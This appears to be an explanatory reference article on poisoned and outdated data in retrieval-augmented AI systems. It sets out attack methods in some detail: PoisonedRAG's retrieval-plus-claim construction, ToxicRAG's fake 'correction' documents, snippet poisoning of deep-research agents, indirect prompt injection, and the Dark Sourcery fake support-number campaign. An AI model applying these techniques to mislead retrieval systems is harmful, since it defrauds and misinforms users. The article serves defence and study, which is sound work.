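# Poisoned and outdated data in AI retrieval systems: integrity checks and time limits on cached records

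## How does a retrieval system get its data, and what can go wrong on the way?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents fetched for the question as well as from what it learned in training. Examples include a company assistant that looks things up in the staff handbook and a chatbot that searches the web before it replies. A document can be corrected in a minute, whereas retraining a model is slow and expensive, and an answer drawn from a document can include a citation. But the answer is only as good as the text that reaches the model. That text has usually been copied several times, and different organisations may keep the copies for different lengths of time.

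A retrieval system's corpus is the set of documents it can search, and a record's upstream source is the site, database or feed from which the system copied it. The operator's control over each varies widely. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) contrasts the curated stores of ordinary RAG, where few people can write, with the open web that deep-research agents use. These agents run many searches for one question and write a report with sources. On the open web, the upstream source may be a Reddit thread or a Wikipedia article, which almost anyone can add to. It may also be a data feed. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation lists real-time third-party feeds for sports, weather and finance among the sources its tool can return.

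### One record, from the web page to the answer

Suppose a public agency pays a heating grant every year. A page on its website is headed "Heating grant: claims for this winter", and the sentence "Claims must reach us by 15 March" appears some way below the heading. Last year's deadline was 31 March. A resident asks an AI assistant when she has to file.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the route from source to answer into six stages: the external source, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, assembly of the prompt, generation, and delivery of the response. The agency's sentence can be lost or altered at any of them.

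The system first fetches the page, but it may read a stored copy instead of visiting the live site. Given a web address, the tool described in Google Cloud's *URL context* looks in Google's stored web index and goes to the live page only if the index has no copy. The tool can therefore return an old copy after the page has changed, and the documentation warns that some information may be stale. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* also keeps a cache and may not return the latest version of a page, but it attaches a retrieval time to the text.

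Some customers prefer to search stored pages because doing so does not reveal to an outside search company what their staff are looking up. OpenAI gives developers a live search mode, which is the default, and a cached mode that searches saved web content without going online. AWS has a setting that limits retrieval on Amazon Bedrock, its service for running models, to a stored index and cache. The drawback is that stored pages can be out of date. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* contains no commitment to refresh any particular address by any particular time, and search results do not always include the date on which OpenAI stored the page.

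Next the software splits the page into passages, which engineers call chunks. *Confundo* (2026), a paper on attacks against retrieval systems, describes a common method in which the operator caps the number of words in each chunk and tunes the cap on a small set of test questions. A cap on length can separate text that belongs together. For example, the heading "claims for this winter" can land in one chunk and the sentence with the date in the next, leaving the system with a deadline but nothing to show which year it applies to.

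The software then makes an index, so that it can find the right chunk later. The index may hold counts of words, or embeddings, or both. An embedding is a list of numbers standing for a text's meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. When the resident's question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into numbers too, and the software ranks chunks by how nearly their lists point in the same direction as the question's:

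sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of a chunk. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, so it reaches 1 when they point the same way. The software takes the few chunks with the highest scores, and a second model, the reranker, may then rank them more finely.

A system of this kind chooses which chunks to return by their embeddings, the numbers computed from the text, rather than by their words. These embeddings can be computed on one machine and used on another. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) studies small offline devices that receive their knowledge in update packages. Embedding 950 passages on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, took about 29 minutes, so suppliers commonly ship ready-made embeddings with the text. The device must then decide whether to trust them. Someone could keep the 15 March chunk out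 of the results by tampering with the embeddings alone.

Web search adds another copy at this stage, the short snippet shown with each result. An agent may read the snippet without opening the page, in which case it sees only a few dozen words and none of the surrounding thread. Zhang and colleagues therefore test snippets and full pages as separate settings.

The selected chunks go into the prompt together with the question and, often, an instruction to answer from the chunks alone. A model can follow that instruction even when it knows the answer. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, gave a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model three true passages on the wrong topic, and it declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages, and permission to use its own knowledge, it got 83.7% of the answers right, so it had much of the knowledge it didn't use under the stricter instruction.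 The test covered one small model and 37 distinct questions, mostly about famous people and places, and a larger model or a looser instruction may well produce different results. For the heating grant, though, no model could answer correctly from its own knowledge, because a date the agency set last month is not in any model's training data.

Finally, the system may store the answer in a semantic cache, which lets it reuse the answer when a new question is close enough in meaning to the old one. *From Exact Hits to Close Enough* (Biton and Friedman, 2026) defines "close enough" by the distance between the embeddings of the two questions. GPTCache, an open-source program and the main example in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has a default similarity threshold of 0.8. If the best match reaches the threshold, the system returns the stored answer without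 running the language model. If not, the model writes a new answer, and the system stores it with the question. A neighbour who asks "When does the heating grant close?" may therefore get the resident's answer, and someone asking about last year's grant could wrongly get it too.

Microsoft's setup guide for Azure shows a cache that stores each subscriber's answers separately and expires them after 60 seconds. The 60 seconds start when the cache stores an answer, so an answer based on an eight-month-old copy of a page is already eight months out of date at that point.

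### Who can write to each copy

The deadline now exists in half a dozen places, and a different set of people can alter it in each.

| Copy | What it holds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's page | The original sentence | The agency's web editors and anyone with their passwords; on a forum or wiki, almost anyone |
| Stored page | The text as downloaded on some past day | The operator of the index or cache; indirectly, whoever controlled the page that day |
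| Search result | A title, an address and a snippet | The search company; indirectly, the author of the page |
| Chunks and embeddings | The sentence in pieces, with its numbers | Whoever runs the ingestion software or builds the update package |
| Text on its way into the prompt | The few chunks selected for this question | Whoever controls the software between the index and the model |
| Finished answer | The model's reply, ready for reuse | The operator of the cache; if users share it, any user who asks a question |

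The last row is easy to overlook because ordinary users have no direct access to the answer cache, but each new question they ask can cause the system to write an entry there.

*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) places the main trust boundaries where outside documents enter the system and where retrieved passages enter the prompt. It treats splitting and indexing as internal steps that an attacker can reach only through something upstream. That fits a company that embeds its own documents on its own servers, but it fits the offline device less well because its index comes from outside.

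Retrieval systems can't always pause to inspect new data. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) describes systems with continuous ingestion, where software splits, embeds and inserts new records while users are asking questions. A false record can affect answers as soon as it becomes visible, so any check has to run before then or try to finish before the next question arrives.

### Three ways to get the deadline wrong

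An attacker may forge the date by editing the stored copy to read 15 May, by stealing an editor's password and changing the agency's own page, or by putting up a convincing page elsewhere and hoping that the search finds it. Each method creates a poisoned record, which is a record that someone has inserted or altered to mislead the system.

A record can also become wrong without any interference. If the system keeps using last year's copy, which still gives the deadline as 31 March, that copy is a stale record. A record is also stale if it matches its source but the source itself is out of date, as when the agency moves the deadline and forgets to update its website.

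*The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (Classmethod, 2026) describes what looks like a small real case of the first sort of staleness. An author at this Japanese IT company asked Claude about a new kind of table in the messaging program Slack. Claude's answer gave a limit of 101 rows and linked to the correct page of Slack's documentation, but that page gave the limit as 201. A reader would have had to open the link to notice the error. Changing the model and asking again produced the same wrong number. The author's explanation, that the fetch tool had returned an old copy from its cache, is a reasonable inference.

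The remaining possibility is that the agency itself records the wrong deadline. Suppose a clerk types 25 March instead of 15 March. Every copy of the record is exact and up to date but repeats the error, so the resident files on 20 March and loses her grant.

From the answer alone she could not tell these cases apart, since each can come with a confident sentence and a link to the agency. They call for different questions about the record: *is it unchanged, is it current, and is it true?*

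Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures can help show whether a record has changed. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make and anyone with the public key can check. Either can expose an edit to the stored page, provided that it was made before the edit and the forger cannot replace it. Neither can detect a forgery that was already on the agency's page when the system first copied it, because the system will then compute its hash from a page with the wrong date. Provenance, the recorded history of where a record came from and who changed it, has the same limit. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* includes this case in its description of the attacker, stating that a trusted source may be compromised and that a record from it can have valid provenance and still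 be malicious.

The usual way to keep cached records current is to set a time-to-live (TTL), the longest time a record may be used before the system must check it or fetch it again. A TTL would eventually have replaced last year's date, 31 March. But it would also have replaced a correct copy with the forged date, 15 May, once the forger had changed the agency's page. It would have had no effect on the clerk's mistake.

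An operator cannot tell from a record's contents or age whether it is true. Somebody has to check it against another source, such as the regulation that sets the deadline, or telephone the agency. Even a successful check holds only for that day and for the copy that was checked. A defence against one of these three failures may therefore not protect against the other two.

### False statements and hidden instructions

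A document can also do harm without misstating the deadline. An attacker might hide an instruction in it for the model to ignore the resident's question and ask for her bank details. This is prompt injection, which *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls indirect when the instruction arrives through retrieved documents rather than the user's question. One remedy is to keep instructions strictly separate from retrieved text, so that the model reads the text but never follows instructions in it. This separation doesn't stop a wrong deadline such as "Claims must reach us by 15 May", because the sentence contains no instruction and the model is meant to repeat such information.

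OpenAI lists inaccurate and outdated information separately from malicious instructions among the risks that remain in its stored pages. This reference covers false and outdated content, which overlaps somewhat with malicious instructions because some attackers plant documents that contain commands. Xu and colleagues count those documents as planted content because the attacker first has to get them into the corpus.

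In one survey, 42 of the 64 attack papers work by planting content before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers place their main control at that stage, by checking the corpus's integrity and provenance or cleaning it up afterwards. The gap is somewhat narrower than these counts suggest, because each paper is counted only once and many defences try to catch planted content later, during retrieval or when the model reads it. By then, though, the planted content is already in the corpus, and the defence has to distinguish it from similar passages.

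## How can a few false documents change an answer?

A corpus may hold millions of passages, but a language model reads only the few that the retriever selects for each question. An attacker who wants an assistant to give 15 May as the heating-grant deadline therefore only needs false passages that rank above the agency's page for that question and lead the model to the wrong date.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) planted five short texts for each question they wanted the system to answer wrongly, in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. The system gave the answer they had chosen about 90% of the time.

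### What a planted text has to do

Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can add texts to the corpus but cannot read the rest of it or send questions to the model. The attacker chooses a target question, Q, and a false answer to it, R. Write D for the original corpus, Γ for the planted texts, and E(Q; D ∪ Γ) for the k passages that the retriever selects from both together. A planted text P then has to meet two conditions:

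Retrieval: P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ)

Generation: LLM(Q, {P}) = R

The first condition requires P to be among the selected passages. The second requires the model to give the false answer when P is the only passage it reads. In practice, the model will usually read other passages too, so meeting the second condition doesn't guarantee success. This condition is useful to attackers because they can test it beforehand on their own language model, without knowing what else the corpus contains.

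The attack success rate over M target questions is then

ASR = (1/M) Σᵢ I( LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ )

where I(·) is 1 if the system gives the attacker's answer and 0 if it doesn't.

The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each document from two parts, P = S ⊕ C, where S gets the document retrieved and C states the false claim. They had GPT-4 write each claim in about 30 words and try again whenever a model given only that claim failed to produce the false answer. On average, one to three attempts were enough.

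For S they tried two methods. In the black-box version the attacker knows nothing about the retriever and simply reuses the wording of the target question. In the white-box version the attacker has the retriever's parameters, as anyone does when the operator uses a public embedding model, and searches for the wording that brings the whole text closest to the question:

S = argmax over S′ of sim( f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ C) )

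Here f_Q and f_T are the embedding models for questions and for texts.

The tests used three public sets of questions. Natural Questions comes with 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, HotpotQA with 5.2 million, and MS-MARCO with 8.8 million passages from web pages. Zou and colleagues drew 100 questions from each set, all with short factual answers. They planted five texts per question, and the retriever passed five passages to the model. The success rates below are from tests in which Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers.

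| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| The false claim alone | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| Both parts, black-box | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Both parts, white-box | 97% | 94% | 90% |

Copies of the bare question took all or nearly all of the five places but changed almost no answers. The false claim alone did surprisingly well, and on HotpotQA it succeeded every time without any tuning to the retriever. For some questions, then, an ordinary false statement on the right subject is enough. The black-box version did about as well as the white-box one, so an operator gains little by keeping the choice of retriever secret.

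Across eight models, including GPT-4, the black-box version of the attack succeeded on 88% to 99% of questions. These figures count a response as corrupted if the false answer appears anywhere in it. When Zou and colleagues checked GPT-4's responses to Natural Questions by hand, the rate fell from 97% to 92%. Even before the attack, the systems using PaLM 2 answered only 70% to 83% of the target questions correctly.

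The damage was also very narrow. When Zou and colleagues asked the poisoned system 1,000 other questions, it retrieved the black-box texts for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. An operator who tests the system with general questions would probably see nothing wrong.

### Why the number per question matters more than the share

Five texts among 2.7 million is about one in 540,000. Zou and colleagues repeated the test on a copy of English Wikipedia split into 21 million passages, where five texts is one in 4.2 million. The black-box version of the attack still succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions.

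The extra passages made no difference because hardly any of them were about the question. A retriever ranks passages by their similarity to the question, so articles on medieval bridges do not compete with a page about heating grants, however many there are. The planted texts compete only with passages that are already similar to the question, which for the heating grant might be the agency's page and a few local news stories.

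The mix of passages that reaches the prompt matters much more. When Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five passages were planted, the attack's success rate rose with the number and became very high once four or five were false. With only one or two, the model could often still answer from the true passages.

One simple remedy is to retrieve more passages than an attacker is likely to have planted. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages, about a tenth of them false, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. That is still high when nine in ten passages are genuine. One likely reason is that many of the other 45 passages touch on the subject without stating the right answer, so little in them contradicts the false ones. The success rate also rose again when the attacker planted more texts, and longer prompts cost more to run.

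Two measures that need less computation were less effective. Rewording the user's question before the search lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Deleting duplicate texts by comparing their cryptographic hashes had no effect, because GPT-4 had worded every planted text differently, so no two hashes matched.

### One document instead of five

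An attacker may be able to write to a corpus only once. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) limited every attack they tested to one planted document per question. Under that limit, PoisonedRAG succeeded on only 22% to 46% of questions, which fits the finding that the attack depends on filling most of the prompt.

Their own method, which presents the false answer as a correction, succeeded on 61% to 91%. The false document describes the true answer as formerly accepted, recounts an invented event that made it obsolete, and credits the new answer to several authorities. Because this explains why other passages disagree, it may lead a model to set aside four accurate passages retrieved with it. For the heating grant, a false notice that the agency has extended its deadline would be much more effective than a bare statement of the wrong date. Genuine corrections have the same form, so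 a system can't just distrust every passage that announces a change.

A planted document's rank seems to matter less than its content. On Natural Questions, a planted document ranked first for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG and 47% under ToxicRAG, but ToxicRAG succeeded about twice as often or more with every model.

The test conditions favored the attacker, however. The four models, two versions of Llama 3 and two of Qwen, were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The corpora were also small. The Natural Questions index held 115 to 127 genuine passages, and Lu and colleagues added 100 planted ones, so close to half of the collection was false and almost any search would have returned a planted passage.

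Their MS-MARCO test is more informative because it had 9,139 genuine passages. At least one planted document reached the top five for only 66% of the questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%. The attack seems to have nearly always worked once the retriever selected a planted document, and most failures seem to have occurred because it selected none. A larger corpus could well make such failures more common. Lu and colleagues varied the HotpotQA corpus from 1,000 to 100,000 genuine passages and found that ToxicRAG's success changed less than that of an older single-document attack, but this was a single run.

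The exact figures come from single runs, so they are not very reliable. With Llama 3, the result on Natural Questions was 88% in the main comparison but 71% in a later test of different retrievers that included the same model, retriever and settings. ToxicRAG never led the best rival attack by more than 11 points, so it may not be the strongest of the attacks tested. There is much stronger evidence that one document can be enough to change an answer, since two of the rival methods also succeeded on more than half of the questions in every test.

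### Splitting and reranking the passages

Many working systems split documents into chunks and rerank the search results, but these experiments leave out both stages. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the same attacks with and without these stages on six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max.

The two stages reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 84–93% of questions to 12–17%. They reduced the success rate of Joint-GCG, a stronger attack that tunes its text against both the retriever and the language model, from around 90% to 27–37%.

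Nie and colleagues explain the drop by what happens to a planted text when the software cuts it up. The words that resemble the question may land in one chunk and the false claim in another. The first chunk then answers nothing, and the second may no longer look relevant. They measure this as the share of the text's original similarity to the question that its best chunk keeps:

retention = (highest similarity of any chunk to Q) / (similarity of the whole text to Q)

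In the tests, a chunk needed a retention of about 0.70 to get past the reranker reliably, but PoisonedRAG's texts had a median retention of 0.32 with 128-character chunks.

However, a limit of 128 characters allows only about 20 words, fewer than PoisonedRAG's false claim alone contains. With 512 characters, the median was nearly 0.4 higher, close to the threshold, and chunks of several hundred words would leave most planted texts whole. Splitting text into chunks that large may therefore protect a system much less than the headline figures suggest.

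The protection also depends on the attacker not preparing for it. Nie and colleagues developed a new attack in which they prepared the text using several chunk sizes and a substitute reranker, so that each chunk reads as a complete answer wherever the text is split. It succeeded on 89% to 96% of questions with both chunking and reranking in place. When they prepared the text without the reranker, the success rate with GPT-4o fell from 92% to 56%. An attacker who can experiment on similar open-source models can apparently get past these stages, but one who copies a published method without adapting it will often fail.

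The three larger models in that study are the strongest attacked in any of these experiments, but newer models have since overtaken them. Nie and colleagues' adapted attack did about as well against DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max as against Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which gives little sign that more capable models resist better. A more capable model might still detect that a passage contradicts the others or that no other source reports the supposed change. But no model has learned the heating-grant deadline in training, and a well-written false notice looks much like a real one.

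### Editing a passage after the search

Someone who controls the software between the index and the model doesn't need to get a false document retrieved, because they can change the text of passages the system has already selected. Fasolino tested this on the same small Llama 3.1 system that declined to answer from off-topic passages. A program swapped names, changed numbers or inserted a "not" in up to all three retrieved passages.

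| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Answers that contained the false detail | Answers that declined to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

When one passage out of three was altered, the system lost more than a third of the answers it would otherwise have got right. Many of the lost answers were refusals, so the figures in that column are not attack success rates. The model repeated the false detail in at most 23.5% of its answers, and more than half of those answers also described the context as insufficient. A refusal still fails the resident because it doesn't give her the deadline, but it is less harmful than confidently giving her the wrong date.

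The model repeated swapped names and changed numbers in about 15% of answers, but it repeated inserted negations in only 1%. A deadline is a number, so a changed deadline is the kind of edit the model repeated more often.

Crude edits may also explain why refusals were so common. The program that altered the passages followed fixed rules and sometimes produced nonsense, such as a passage that put the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany". A careful human forger would probably get fewer refusals and more false answers. The estimates are also rough. The row for three altered passages is based on only 105 runs, and its 95% interval for lost answers extends from 51.5% to 92%. Fasolino withdrew the main figures from an earlier published version of the experiment after finding an altered passage in the baseline, which was supposed to be clean. The numbers above come from the repeat.

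### Agents that search the open web

In all of these experiments, the attacker already had write access to the corpus or the passages. On the open web, anyone can write to some of the pages that a system reads, but nobody can be sure which pages it will retrieve. This is even harder to predict for a deep-research agent, which generates many searches from one question.

Zhang and colleagues found that these searches often return the same pages for different questions. They gave three open-source agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) 176 questions in 11 topic clusters, such as cancelling a cable subscription, choosing antivirus software or finding brunch. Pages on sites where users write the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 clusters had a user-written page that came up for two or more questions.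 OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 separate questions comparing products.

An attacker can therefore choose which page to alter without knowing the exact question. To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues invented a product or business for each cluster and added a recommendation of about 13 words to the search snippet of one frequently retrieved page. They made the change in software between the search engine and the agent, so they published nothing false on the web. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reports.

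| Agent | Runs in which the search returned the altered snippet | Reports naming the invented product, all runs | Reports naming it, when the search returned the snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The study's best-known figure, 38% to 51%, comes from the last column. According to the detailed results, it is the share of reports that mention the invented product, counting only runs in which the search returned the altered snippet. The abstract instead describes it as the share that cite the attacker's text. Over all runs, 22% to 37% of reports mentioned the product. Citation was more common, at 60% to 100% of runs in which the search returned the snippet, since a report can cite a page without naming the product planted there.

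A second experiment used whole Reddit threads and added about 130 words to the end of each. The abstract describes this as poisoning an entire subreddit, although the test altered three pages per topic. As with PoisonedRAG, a tiny share of the text was enough to change the output. The added words made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of the text that the agents retrieved, yet the invented product appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports.

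Some subjects were much easier to corrupt than others. When the search returned the altered snippet, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency investment appeared in 0% to 30%. The attack could not begin for weight-loss supplements because the agents rarely retrieved the same user-written page twice. Zhang and colleagues suggest that official health sites dominate the search results for that subject.

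The set-up favoured the attacker in two ways. Zhang and colleagues chose the target pages from records of the agents' own searches, whereas an outsider would have to guess them from ordinary search results. They also saw four-fifths of the cluster's questions when writing each recommendation. But they put the added text at the end of the page or snippet, the least prominent position, and a real attacker could choose a more prominent one.

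The researchers counted the sources cited in commercial products' reports but did not attack the products, since that would have meant publishing false material. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI's Deep Research. This large difference between two similar products suggests that the choice of sources may affect exposure to false documents at least as much as the choice of model. Citations are an imperfect guide, however, because an agent can use a page without citing it.

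After an early version of the study became public, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements recognised that people were planting material there to influence AI answers and changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions about little-studied supplements through Co-STORM, with a recommendation for a non-existent compound added to one page. The compound appeared in 46 reports, or 10%.

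Zhang and colleagues also tested three kinds of defence. The simplest was to block user-written sites, which stops this attack by removing the pages it relies on. Blocking lowered the average quality score for Co-STORM only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5 and slightly reduced the variety of sources. The researchers still conclude that it makes reports worse, arguing that an automatic grader's scores mostly reflect good writing and would hardly change if first-hand experience were missing. That is plausible for questions about restaurants or cancelling a contract, where other customers may be the best source, but they did not measure it. Blocking also does not stop false pages on sites that are not on the blocklist.

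The second defence was to screen the retrieved text. Zhang and colleagues looked for unusually high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text, because some older attacks produce garbled wording. The planted snippets were more fluent than real users' comments, so a perplexity filter would have discarded the genuine comments first. They also calculated that having a language model inspect every retrieved page would add 33% to 61% to the number of model calls, but they did not measure how many false passages this would catch.

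The third defence was to look for signs of manipulation in the finished report. A corrupted report closely resembled the clean report on the same question, because the attack adds a sentence or two and leaves the rest unchanged. The two were more alike than clean reports on different questions in the same cluster. The test also requires a clean version for comparison, which the operator would not have in practice. Methods that compare or weigh the source documents themselves need separate treatment.

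### Planted pages in live products

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested whether a blog post could change what real chatbots say. He had heard it could be that easy, according to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He put an article on his own little-visited website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then credited him with the skill. The work took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

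Gizmodo also pointed out that the subject was easy to dominate because almost nobody had ever searched for it. Germain easily met PoisonedRAG's retrieval condition because there was nothing to outrank. His test shows that these products will repeat a claim with a single source, but not that one blog post could displace an airline's real telephone number or a well-documented date.

The same disagreement applies to state propaganda. In October 2025 *Wired* reported that chatbots were pushing sanctioned Russian propaganda, and Zhang and colleagues cite this as evidence that manipulation already happens outside the laboratory. Others reply that such sources appear mainly where little else has been written, so they reflect a gap in the available material more than a successful campaign. Germain's article shows how this can happen without any campaign. But both explanations can be true, because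 a propagandist can look for gaps and fill them. Zhang and colleagues recount that a single editor wrote hundreds of false articles on Russian history for Chinese Wikipedia, which went undiscovered for over a decade. To tell the explanations apart, a study would have to compare questions that have many good sources with questions that have few. If gaps are the main cause, publishing accurate pages on neglected subjects should help more than blocking particular sites.

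About three months after Germain's test, Google reworded its spam rules to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The earlier definition mentioned only attempts to rank content highly, according to a comparison by Search Engine Land. According to PPC Land (2026), the change came on 15 May, and Google described it as a clarification that its existing rules already covered AI answers. The rules allow Google to act against an offending page, but someone has to find the page first.

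In December 2025 the security company Aurascape described how fraudsters had planted fake customer-service numbers that turned up in answers from Perplexity, an AI search service, and in Google's AI Overviews. Gizmodo reported that the pages listing the numbers matched the exact wording of questions customers were likely to ask. PoisonedRAG's black-box attack uses the same method.

A larger campaign of this kind, called Dark Sourcery, came to light in September 2026. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* reports that researchers had detected active attacks on 374 brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks. A customer who asked how to cancel a flight could get the number of a call centre that charged far more than the official fees. The figure of 374 comes from one security company, Vigilance Security, and is the number of brands the fraudsters impersonated,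 not the number of false answers or victims. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* notes that the full extent of the campaign is unknown.

Other reports give some idea of the harm. The Points Guy's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026) describes how Marcia Hannon rang a number that Google had displayed while she was trying to rebook six elderly travellers with Swiss International Air Lines. She signed a form, and American Express flagged the resulting $4,500 charge on her card as suspicious. Dagens PS's *5 000 samtal till falsk SAS-support* reports that two telephone companies in Norway recorded more than 5,000 calls to three fake airline phone lines from 1 September onwards, over 900 of which lasted more than ten minutes. The fraudsters had also spread these numbers through Instagram and imitation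 websites, so an unknown share of the callers never consulted an AI system.

The fraudsters planted many of the files on real university and government websites that they had broken into. Dagens PS names Rutgers University and the University of California, Merced. A system that checked the source of a file planted on a university's website would correctly identify the university.

The Dark Sourcery researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. By Globes' account, Google replied that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its programme for rewarding reports of security flaws. This doesn't contradict its spam policy, but it means that Google treats planted answers as a content quality problem rather than a security breach. OpenAI closed the report because the results were "not reproducible", as a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Such variation is normal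 for this kind of attack. In Zhang and colleagues' snippet experiment, the invented product appeared in only 22% to 37% of reports, depending on the agent, but an attack with that success rate could still mislead many users. A single repeat without the false answer is therefore weak evidence that the attack has failed, and a fair test would ask the question many times and count the false answers.

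Removing the planted pages may not end the problem either. The researchers told Globes that thousands of new posts appeared every day, and that after a website deleted a post, AI systems still got the false number from archived copies.

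## How does outdated data mislead when nobody has tampered with it?

The fake telephone numbers stayed in circulation because archived copies remained after the posts were gone. Copies of genuine pages can also remain after the source changes. A resident who asks for the heating-grant deadline may get last year's date, 31 March, from a saved copy of a page that the agency has since replaced.

### Four ways a record goes out of date

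In the simplest case, an agency changes its page and the system keeps using an old copy. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP03 Ground agent cognition in real information*, a guide for developers, warns that a knowledge base filled at launch and never refreshed becomes a source of wrong answers. Fetching the page again often enough solves the problem.

The agency may instead delete the page. Its passages can stay in the index, because deleting a page from a website doesn't remove the chunks and embeddings that other systems have made from it. Marking those passages as invalid may not be enough either. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) investigates this problem in systems that store facts for AI agents. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) found that one such system, Graphiti, marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid but ignored the marks in its default search. The current fact came first for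 only 35% of questions, and for 83% once Murshed made the search put valid entries first.

An index can also hold both old and new versions of a page. The resident's question resembles last year's page as closely as this year's, so ranking by similarity doesn't reliably put the current one first. Murshed tested this with 468 facts that had changed, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for, and an embedding search put an outdated version first 53% of the time. Replacing an old record whenever a very similar one arrives doesn't reliably fix this. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that contradictions are on average closer to the original text than restatements are, because changing "port 8000" to "port 8080" is a smaller edit than rephrasing the sentence. The software has to recognise that two records give different values for the same property of the same thing.

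Finally, the source itself may be out of date, as when the agency forgets to update its website. In that case, even a copy made a minute ago is wrong.

### Why the answer still matches its source

A common safeguard checks whether the retrieved text supports the answer. This catches a deadline the model invented, but the answers in all four of these cases pass, because the answer and the passage both give 31 March and the check compares nothing else. The citation is also accurate, and an old page can still carry a valid digital signature.

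A stricter check could look for contradictions among the retrieved passages. That would help when the search returns both versions of the page, although it wouldn't show which is current. If the search returns only the old version, the check will find no contradiction. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a set of test questions about company documents, includes this situation and notes that the system will then report outdated information as fact.

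### How much one outdated passage costs

In *HOH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the damage on a large scale. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and found about 3.7 million pairs of old and new sentences. They used simple rules to remove spelling corrections and similar edits, then used a small language model, trained on about 2,000 human-labelled pairs, to identify factual changes. This left about 134,000 pairs.

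For each remaining pair, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a question with two answers, one from the old sentence and one from the new. For example, "Who is the current Master of the Horse?" has the outdated answer Lord de Mauley and the current answer Lord Ashton of Hyde. The benchmark keeps both sentences as evidence. After automatic quality checks, it contained 96,124 questions. Human reviewers checked 500 of them and found at least 98% sound on each criterion.

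Ouyang and colleagues tested three open models on 10,000 questions and GPT-4o on 1,000. Each prompt in the comparison below contained two passages. An off-target passage resembles the question but doesn't answer it.

| Model | Correct, with current and off-target passages | Correct, with current and outdated passages | Wrong, with current and outdated passages | Wrong, with outdated and off-target passages |
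|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.2% | 83.0% | 10.1% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 93.6% | 78.1% | 12.6% | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 68.1% | 17.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.8% | 55.6% | 21.7% | 71.2% |

The remaining answers expressed uncertainty. One outdated passage therefore lowered accuracy by 10 to 24 percentage points, even though the correct answer was also in the prompt. Off-target passages did little harm by comparison. With six of them, Llama 3.1 70B still answered 92.6% of questions correctly.

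An outdated passage without the current one was worse than no passage. With no documents, Llama 3.1 70B gave a wrong answer to 29% of questions and mostly replied that it was unsure. With only an outdated passage, it gave a wrong answer to 83%. Nothing in such a prompt shows that a newer version exists, so a stale index can lead a model to give a confident wrong answer when it would otherwise have said it was unsure.

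All of these losses occurred even though every prompt with documents included the current date, the date each document was last modified, and an instruction to answer with up-to-date information. Ouyang and colleagues report no run without these dates and the instruction, so the benchmark doesn't show how much they helped.

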